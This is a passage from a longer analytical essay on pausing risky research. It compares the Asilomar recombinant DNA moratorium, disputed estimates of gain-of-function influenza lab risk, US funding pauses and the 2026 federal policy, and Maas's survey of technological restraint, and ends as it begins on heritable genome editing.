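The recombinant DNA moratorium offers much less support for the claim that competing AI companies would observe a voluntary pause. The biologists competed mainly for credit, and most of them depended on a few public funders. AI companies compete for revenue and investment, and no funder has comparable influence over all of them. A pause on training more capable models would also stop the companies' main work, while the biologists suspended only a few types of experiment.

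The false alarm of 1974 also does not show that warnings about AI are false, because whether *E. coli* K-12 can cause an epidemic has no bearing on what an AI system might do.

It is hard to infer from Asilomar how scientists would behave if a danger turned out to be real. Grace doubts that the participants would have shut down a large part of their field if the experiments had looked seriously risky but the evidence had remained weak. Their precautions might not have been enough either. She imagines a laboratory where organisms escape about once a month until safety measures halve the rate. The measures would prevent half of the harm if the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape could destroy civilization.

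## Gain-of-function research: how large is the danger?

The organizers of the Asilomar conference expected their first estimates of risk to be intuitive. Forty years later, scientists arguing about gain-of-function research had accident records and computer simulations but came no closer to agreement. Two estimates of the chance that one laboratory will start an influenza pandemic, published six weeks apart and based on the same records, differ by a factor of about 40 million.

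### What the H5N1 studies found

In the early 2000s the bird flu virus H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. It rarely spread between people, but virologists feared that it might evolve to do so. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* (2021), two laboratories independently looked for genetic changes that would help the virus spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in nature. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other.

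Both teams produced viruses that, with only a small number of genetic changes, spread through the air between ferrets, the animals thought to resemble people most closely in how they catch and pass on flu. Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". It later emerged that the virus spread less easily between ferrets than seasonal flu does, and that none of the six ferrets that caught it through the air had died. The dispute over the two studies led to a voluntary pause in 2012 and the American funding pause of 2014.

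### The claimed benefits

Supporters claim that this research improves surveillance. Birds carry many flu viruses, and a list of worrying genetic changes could help officials decide which ones to investigate and which to make vaccines against in advance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses such a list. In presentations to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, collected in the board's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), the head of the CDC's influenza division called the list critical to investigating H5N1 cases in Cambodia and assessing H7N9, another bird flu virus.

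Supporters also point out that only an experiment could prove H5N1 capable of spreading between mammals. Before the studies, some influenza experts doubted that the virus was a major pandemic threat.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, which allows experiments that endanger human life only if safer methods can't achieve the same benefits. They argue that safer methods would do more for surveillance and vaccine design. Some of these, such as computer modelling and chemical studies of separate parts of a virus, can't infect anybody.

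Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, add that the experiments should be compared with whatever else the same money would pay for. The research that would replace them could also have the unforeseeable benefits that supporters sometimes cite. Lipsitch and Inglesby also saw no sign that the studies had changed anyone's preparations for H5N1, since some governments were already stockpiling vaccine.

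Their best argument is that genetic changes are a poor guide to which strains will cause pandemics. The same change can have different effects in different strains, and nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic began. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked a change that experts regarded as a warning sign, so officials relying on the list of such changes might have dismissed it. The CDC uses the list, which shows that the information is in demand but not that it improves decisions.

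### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated the danger by multiplying four numbers.

1. Infections in the laboratory. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with specially regulated pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels. They had accumulated about 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a rate of 0.2% a year.
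2. The chance that one infection spreads widely. Merler and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated an escape, and Lipsitch and Inglesby took from this a chance of 10% to 20%. Simpler models gave 5% to 60%, and they used the wider range.
3. The share of people infected. Past influenza pandemics reached 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion.
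4. The share of infected people who die. They assumed between 1%, for a much weakened virus, and 60%, the rate among recorded H5N1 cases.

The first two numbers give the yearly chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic:

0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%.

The other two give the number of deaths:

7 billion × 24% × 1% = 17 million, and 7 billion × 38% × 60% = 1.6 billion.

For each laboratory-year, Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded the chance of a pandemic to between 0.01% and 0.1% and put the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million. Their inputs support this range fairly well, giving about 1,700 to 1.9 million without rounding. But the paper as first published put the deaths in a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million must be a slip, because 0.01% of it is only 200, not 2,000.

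The highest expected toll is more than 1,000 times the lowest, mainly because the assumed death rate varies by a factor of 60. Nobody can know how deadly a strain will be before it exists. The infection rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four events, and a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.5% would fit them reasonably well. A second set of records, from the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

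Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Laboratories that do this work usually take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look too low, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

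### Why Fouchier's figure is so much lower

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American records and adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory. He estimated that one of his staff would catch the virus less than once in a million years and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. The table breaks the difference between the two estimates into eight steps and gives the replies from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

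| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (none, which he treats as fewer than one) | 4 | He drops the bacterial infections but keeps the years of work on bacteria |
| Counts 10 people with access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Many people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
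| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | The accident rate already reflects vaccination against many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic, even if all goes well |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for doing the experiments |

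Fouchier was right that an average for all laboratories may not fit an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra precautions. Fouchier also noted that a decade of similar transmission studies had led to no recorded infections. But he acknowledged that nobody had measured how well most of these precautions work, and he relied on guesses that he called conservative.

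His first adjustment has little justification. When an event has not happened in some number of years, statisticians usually divide three by that number to get the highest plausible yearly rate. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this is 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% he was trying to improve on. Many of those years were also spent on bacteria, so the right number of years would be smaller and the resulting rate higher.

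A bigger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the precautions together as if they would fail independently. Antiviral drugs, quarantine and most of the reduction in shedding all depend on someone noticing the exposure. Together, he credits them with cutting the risk by a factor of 50,000. But if one exposure in 20 goes unnoticed, the low end of the 5% to 15% range from Merler and colleagues' simulation, these precautions can't cut the total risk by more than a factor of 20, however well they work in the other 19 cases. That reduces Fouchier's 33 billion years to about 13 million.

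Some accidents also bypass a laboratory's precautions entirely. In three incidents at the CDC that came to light in 2014, staff sent other laboratories material that they wrongly believed was harmless. One incident involved anthrax, another Ebola, and the third a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus. This put people in the receiving laboratories at risk, because they had no reason to take special care.

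Fouchier says that viruses adapted to ferrets are unlikely to spread as well among people. If so, an accident would be less dangerous, but the experiments would also be a poorer guide to natural threats. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose, for illustration, that only a quarter of these strains are dangerous to people. Their risk estimate would then fall by three-quarters and still be very high, but officials who used the results to identify threatening viruses would be wrong at least three times out of four. Fouchier replies that researchers can learn basic biology from ferrets, as immunologists do from mice, and check the results before applying them to people. That is a fair defence of the science, but it weakens the claim that the results are useful for surveillance now.

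Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, because natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. Whether this is true depends on the disputed estimate of laboratory risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts 14 laboratories doing this kind of bird flu research in 2017. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 14 laboratories would together have a 0.14% to 1.7% chance of starting a pandemic each year, compared with about 3.3% from nature. On Fouchier's figures the chance would be negligible, but only if every laboratory were as careful as his own. Klotz (2015), who put the number of laboratories at 30, thought it highly unlikely that they all would be. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, Fouchier (2015) answered that such arguments were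 not valid reasons to restrict one particular line of virus research.

### The Gryphon study

During the funding pause, NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent study of the risks and benefits. The version released in December 2015 was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

Gryphon's analysts traced how an accident could infect someone, then simulated whether the infection would escape local control and how many people might die. Where the scientific literature had gaps, they interviewed laboratory staff. They studied theft, sabotage and misuse of published results separately, and assessed the benefits by reading the literature and questioning researchers. They compared altered viruses with natural ones throughout.

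The slides that Gryphon presented to the NSABB in January 2016 include these findings:

- Few accidents, even with the most contagious flu viruses, would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.
- A flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits they considered would be less dangerous than the natural virus of 1918.
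- Malicious acts could be as dangerous as accidents. If someone secretly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents.
- Experiments that help vaccine strains grow faster have unique benefits. Experiments on transmissibility help officials assess new animal viruses, but other kinds of data contribute more.

The last finding partly supports the critics, because the most valuable experiments were not the ones that had caused the alarm. Inglesby told the board that including so much uncontroversial work had made the risks look smaller and the benefits larger. He also objected that most people interviewed about benefits supported the research or worked for institutions that did. He rejected the 1918 virus as a benchmark because Gryphon itself estimated that an accident with a similar virus could kill 80 million people. Fouchier complained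 that the study ignored extra precautions like his.

Gryphon's task had included measuring the absolute risk of an accident, but the necessary data didn't exist. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error was the largest source of risk in their study. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, a study of bites to veterinary technicians, so they had to borrow most of their rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

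Others have still used the report to get absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses its estimates of a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident with this kind of research in the United States will cause a pandemic, and of 4 million to 80 million deaths if one does. Multiplying these gives between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. The paper then doubles the chance to allow for deliberate misuse and quadruples it to allow for research in other countries, which brings it to between 0.016% and 0.8% a year. The American range is similar to Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it covers a whole country and theirs covers a single laboratory. Gryphon's figures therefore imply a lower risk than theirs, though still a vastly higher one than Fouchier's.

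### Accident records

Accident data have improved little since. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. These cases show that dangerous viruses can escape from laboratories, but we can't calculate an accident rate from them because nobody knows how many accidents went unreported or how many years of work the laboratories had done. In 2017 Ritterson and Casagrande could not even find out how many high-containment laboratories were operating in the United States.

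American records from 2004 to 2010 contain 639 reports of possible releases and 11 infections across all safety levels. According to Merler and colleagues, none of the 11 people died or infected anyone else. This is only mildly reassuring about influenza, since none of them had caught a virus.

COVID-19 made the dispute far more political, but scientists have not established where the virus came from. Proof of a laboratory origin would show that an accident can start a pandemic, and would be a strong reason to take the higher estimates seriously. However, that accident would be a single event, and might have involved a different kind of research from the H5N1 experiments. Proof of a natural origin would not make laboratories safer. When the US government announced an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in 2026, the main claims on both sides had changed little.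 Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the government's view that the risks of some studies outweigh their benefits, and critics who say that stopping them will leave the country less prepared.

### Estimating a catastrophe that has not happened

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving the chance of a disaster really gives the chance if its own reasoning is sound. To get the overall chance, *P*, readers have to allow for an error:

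*P* = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

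Fouchier's estimate is so low that even a small chance of error in his reasoning greatly raises the overall risk. His highest figure amounts to a 3 in 100 billion chance of a pandemic per year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and that in that case the true figure is 0.01%, the lowest given by Lipsitch and Inglesby. The overall chance is then about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his own figure. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, that means 17 expected deaths a year from one laboratory. A 1% chance of serious error is generous to him. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

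When an estimated risk is this close to zero, almost any correction will raise it, even though a mistake in most estimates is just as likely to have made the risk look too high as too low. Allowing for mistakes changes Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate much less, because a chance of 0.01% to 0.1% is not small compared with the likely effect of an error. The true risk for a well-run laboratory is still probably below their range, perhaps far below it, but nobody has good grounds for a figure like once in 33 billion years.

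Scientists could narrow the disagreement without making any dangerous viruses. They could measure how often laboratory workers make mistakes, test how well precautions work, and record near misses as airlines do. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Regulators then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame, and the accident rate has since fallen by about two-thirds, though other improvements may also have contributed.

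Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year would do much to fill the gaps in biosafety. That was about a thousandth of the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The NSABB recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, but the White House left the database out of its January 2017 guidance.

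## Gain-of-function research: what the pauses and bans did

Scientists and officials had to decide whether this work should go on, even though they didn't agree on how dangerous it was. Flu researchers stopped part of it voluntarily in 2012. The US government withheld money from a wider set of projects in 2014 and again in 2025, and in July 2026 it announced a ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. These measures stopped dozens of projects, but hardly anyone has followed what the researchers did next.

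### The voluntary pause and the funding pause

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers led by Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to stop experiments that might help H5N1 spread among mammals. They announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. Yandell explains in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they wanted to give the community time. The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, and a month later the US government published new policies for work with H5N1 and certain other pathogens.

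Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had already finished the disputed experiments when the pause began, so they gave up less by pausing than it might seem. The pause applied only to researchers who joined it, and those researchers, who were waiting to resume their work, decided when it should end.

NIH halted 21 projects under the funding pause of October 2014 and later exempted 10 of them, so about half of the work officials first considered too risky to fund went ahead.

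| Measure | Whom it bound | How long it lasted | What the time was for | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary H5N1 pause | Flu researchers who joined | January 2012 to January 2013 | Public discussion and new rules | The researchers' own decision |
| Funding pause | Anyone seeking US money for the restricted flu, SARS and MERS work | October 2014 to December 2017 | A study of risks and benefits, then a new policy | A new review framework |
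| Suspensions under Executive Order 14292 | Holders of flagged federal grants | Since 2025 | A new policy | Nothing yet |

The funding pause had the best plan for learning about the risk, but the Gryphon study did not measure the absolute risk. Officials lifted the pause after more than three years because they had agreed on a procedure for reviewing projects. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended in much the same way after seven months.

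### The frameworks of 2017 and 2024

Under the 2017 framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH could fund them. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

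Perhaps few proposals were dangerous enough to need review. Britschgi argues that funding agencies failed to refer the ones that were. NIH funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the 2014 pause, and the panel never examined them after 2017. Britschgi calls this gain-of-function research, while NIH officials have denied that it met the government's definition. In either case, NIH was deciding whether the restrictions applied to work it had chosen to fund.

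The Biden administration tried to fix some of these problems in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the new policy covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than officials had first proposed. People on both sides responded fairly well. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who has warned against impeding useful virus research, was also fairly positive.

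Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the stricter review, so the policy might have failed as its predecessor did. Britschgi writes that the Trump administration suspended the policy in January 2025, before it took effect. NIH (2026) told researchers that a May 2025 executive order superseded NIH's version of the rules.

### Executive Order 14292 and the suspended grants

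President Trump signed that order, number 14292, on 5 May 2025. It required agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until 2 September to write a replacement for the 2024 policy. The office missed the deadline by almost 11 months. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist, advised NIH on the drafts until it dismissed him that August. He told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay and said officials had argued mainly about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

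The suspensions came much faster. Within two days of the order, NIH stopped considering new grants for such work. In June it ended support for projects by foreign organizations in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and announced it would suspend the rest. In July it suspended 40 projects.

Many of these were very different from the ferret experiments. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among them. Tuberculosis killed 1.3 million people the year before, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune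 system. A scientist who exposes bacteria to a drug and studies the survivors has, in a sense, produced resistant bacteria, but such bacteria also arise in patients.

People who wanted tighter rules disliked the list as well. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the new definition but were missing from the list. He said the NIH staff responsible for virology had failed to report them.

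NIH also blamed its staff, but for a different reason. Its statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might fit the definition and then "inappropriately" removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with a final decision to follow. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says that in doing so he overrode experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had considered safe.

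Both complaints about the list may well be right. NIH could have both suspended harmless bacterial research and missed dangerous virus research, because a broad definition helps little if the people applying it disagree about its purpose. The pause is also no longer short. The 40 projects were still suspended when the government released its new policy a year later, and NIH had added at least several more by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the projects that puzzled scientists studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

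### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July. The policy restricts two categories of research.

The first is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. This is work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences":

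1. Making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms.
2. Disrupting useful immune responses to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective.
3. Making it resistant to useful drugs or other protection, or harder to detect.
4. Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. Changing which species or tissues it can infect.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.
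7. Creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the influenza virus of 1918.

Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research. They may fund "potential" DGOF research, which could result in one of these outcomes, only after an independent board has reviewed it to make sure it isn't the prohibited kind.

The second category is international research of concern. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research in other foreign countries by institutions or individuals of concern. Before funding other risky foreign projects, they must assess the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work.

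Earlier American rules relied on lists of pathogens. This policy has no list, which makes it harder for researchers to avoid review by choosing an unlisted virus. But its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, so much ordinary microbiology could produce one of the seven outcomes. The clause about consequences is mostly what separates that work from DGOF research. The policy's examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Most of the tuberculosis studies would probably fall outside the clause if officials read it strictly.

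The boundary between prohibited and reviewable work is also vague. The prohibited category requires a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and the reviewable category requires a likelihood that experts would call "non-trivial". A virologist who sees a one-in-20 chance that a mutation will make a virus more transmissible can't tell from these terms which category applies.

The government is not consistent about benefits either. In the opening paragraph, it describes research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks and says nobody should do it "in any circumstance". In a footnote to the definition, it tells readers to weigh the possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Officials who follow the footnote could approve a good deal of research that the opening paragraph seems to exclude.

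### Review and penalties

A proposal that might involve DGOF research goes through five steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the work might meet either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
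3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place.
4. A single board serving the whole government reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. In a declared emergency or for national security, agency heads can request a review within 30 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

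This policy comes close to the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle, since researchers have to show that their work isn't dangerous before they receive any money. It also has no equivalent of the waiver that agency heads could grant under the 2014 pause, and offers only a faster review in an emergency.

Huxiu reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be grading their own homework. This is only partly true, because the agencies set up the board and its recommendation does not bind them. But the board must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, and it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers attested that their work was not DGOF. It would therefore be harder for an agency to ignore the rules unnoticed than it was in 2017.

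Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A researcher's violation may also count as the employer's. Grant conditions will make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which an institution that knowingly makes false statements to get federal money can owe three times what the government lost.

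If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the DGOF definition, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognize the problem can face the same penalties as one who hides it.

None of this is working yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines of 90 days for the board and 120 for guidance, and kept the flagged projects paused until both exist. Even if counted from the release date, those periods ended on 26 October and 25 November. The policy itself gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one section and 180 in another, which would allow them until January 2027. In early December 2026 there was no public sign of the board, the guidance or a lawsuit against the policy. Researchers are suing NIH over other cancelled grants, but that dispute concerns subjects such as gender identity and climate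 change, according to Law360's *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told*.

In August, NIH proposed a biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the policy would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research. In October, the agency revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers consider at odds with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

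### Private money and computer-designed pathogens

Under this policy, the government can refuse to fund research, but it can't forbid a company to do it with its own money. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that federal rules generally don't cover privately funded research, except for work with a list of specially regulated pathogens and toxins.

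Institutions that receive federal money must now check all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to their main federal funder each year. The government "strongly" encourages them to prevent such work but doesn't require them to. Institutions without federal money don't have to report anything, though ignoring the policy may count against them if they apply for funds or contracts later.

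Researchers may also use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, as long as no entity of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Drawing the line there makes sense for preventing accidents, because a computer file can't infect anyone, but it makes less sense for preventing misuse, since a workable design might be the hardest part for an attacker to obtain.

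The White House will convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other technology leaders and scientists asked lawmakers to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory, so that there is a check when someone tries to turn a design into physical material.

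### The microbiologists' objection

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had already led 40 organizations in protesting the 2025 suspensions. In its statement on the new policy, ASM (2026) objected that the definitions were broad, the penalties high and the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF research unclear. It predicted that the resulting ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

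Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, thinks the new one is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that scientists often run experiments because they can't predict the results. A policy that defines some research as dangerous by its results can therefore be hard to apply in advance.

Supporters of the ban reply that some experiments are too risky to fund, however carefully people do them. At the signing of the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), he asked scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it is officially high-risk. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from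 ASPR at HHS, adds that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Nickels thinks the rules should protect the public, not the scientists. Ebright, who considers the experiments just as dangerous in the United States, had feared that the government would restrict them only in China and similar countries.

Ebright's argument is a good reason to restrict experiments that could start a pandemic, but not to stop research on treatable tuberculosis. The assurance about medical products does little to reassure scientists doing the basic research that comes before a product. Lipsitch's doubts carry particular weight because he has spent years asking for tighter controls. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the possible ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Clear guidance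 could answer much of the objection, for instance by naming common techniques and low-risk pathogens that need no review. Until it appears, scientists with careers to protect have good reason to avoid any work the policy might cover.

### Where the stopped work went

If researchers respond to a pause by moving abroad or finding other funding, the danger may remain. There is little evidence on whether this happens.

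Some work continues without federal money. In 2022 Boston University defended a disputed experiment on the virus that causes COVID-19 by saying that the government had not funded it, so the federal rules did not apply, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. But the case doesn't show that a restriction had pushed the work towards other funders.

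The evidence from other countries is no better. The count of 14 bird flu laboratories in 2017 suggests that research continued despite the American funding pause, but without a similar count from before the pause, it can't show whether the work shrank, grew or moved.

There also appears to be no count of the scientists who left the field or never entered it. Treatment Action Group warned in 2025 that the suspensions threatened jobs in 10 states, but this was a prediction. No one has estimated how much the pauses delayed treatments or reduced the number of accidents.

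Researchers could find out some of this fairly easily by tracing the 21 projects halted in 2014 and the 40 suspended in 2025 through grant databases and published papers, and by asking the scientists what they did instead. The reports that universities must now make about privately funded work could help too, but agencies will treat them as confidential business information where appropriate, so outsiders may never see them.

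## Other technologies that researchers held back

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks people have forgotten most of the technologies that somebody decided not to build, and so conclude too easily that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long. The pauses in gain-of-function research might suggest that conclusion, because they were partial and disputed.

### Maas's survey of restraint

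In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas surveys many possible cases of technological restraint. He defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, so it can last much longer than a pause. He includes only publicly documented cases and calls the survey unfinished.

Some of his cases are delays, such as that of mechanized sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Others are projects that governments gave up. The United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure its radio communications, and a Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of the internet. Many of the other cases are weapons.

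Maas gives three reasons to think such lists are too short. Some decisions left no public record. People remember weapons that were built and arms control agreements that failed more readily than machines that were never built. When people hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it could never have worked.

These are good reasons to think Maas has missed some cases, but a longer list still wouldn't show how often restraint succeeds. That would also require counting the times when people considered holding back and went ahead anyway. Maas thinks the record is better than people at the time often expected, but he doesn't argue that it makes restraint on AI desirable. He says such restraint may not be desirable, and recommends studying it as a backup strategy.

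Many of the projects on his list may have ended simply because they cost too much or didn't work.

The first example is the electric car, which had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. Maas attributes its decline to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But touring required range, and a battery then held far less energy than a tank of petrol, so the objection seems right here. Also, nobody gave up electric cars because they were dangerous.

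The second is the nuclear-powered aircraft, which Maas says was abandoned because of both risk and cost. These are hard to separate because a reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the crew, and the shielding makes an aircraft expensive and slow. Designers who cared less about radiation could have built a cheaper one. People did hold back partly because of danger in this case, but we can infer little from it about what they would do with a dangerous technology that was also cheap and useful.

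Maas acknowledges that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure was the real reason in only "a few cases". He argues that the other reasons still matter because they show governments more ways to influence a technology. That may be so, but the length of the list is a poor guide to how scientists respond to an early warning. Two recent cases are more useful because in both, scientists named the danger and asked their colleagues to stop.

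### Heritable human genome editing

Doctors can already treat some genetic diseases by editing DNA in a patient's blood or other tissues, and the patient's children don't inherit these changes. Heritable editing alters sperm, eggs or embryos, so later generations may inherit the changes, including any mistakes.

In October 2015, a UNESCO panel of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and government ministers called for a halt to editing the human germline, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington said in a nonbinding statement that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. They supported laboratory research in the meantime.

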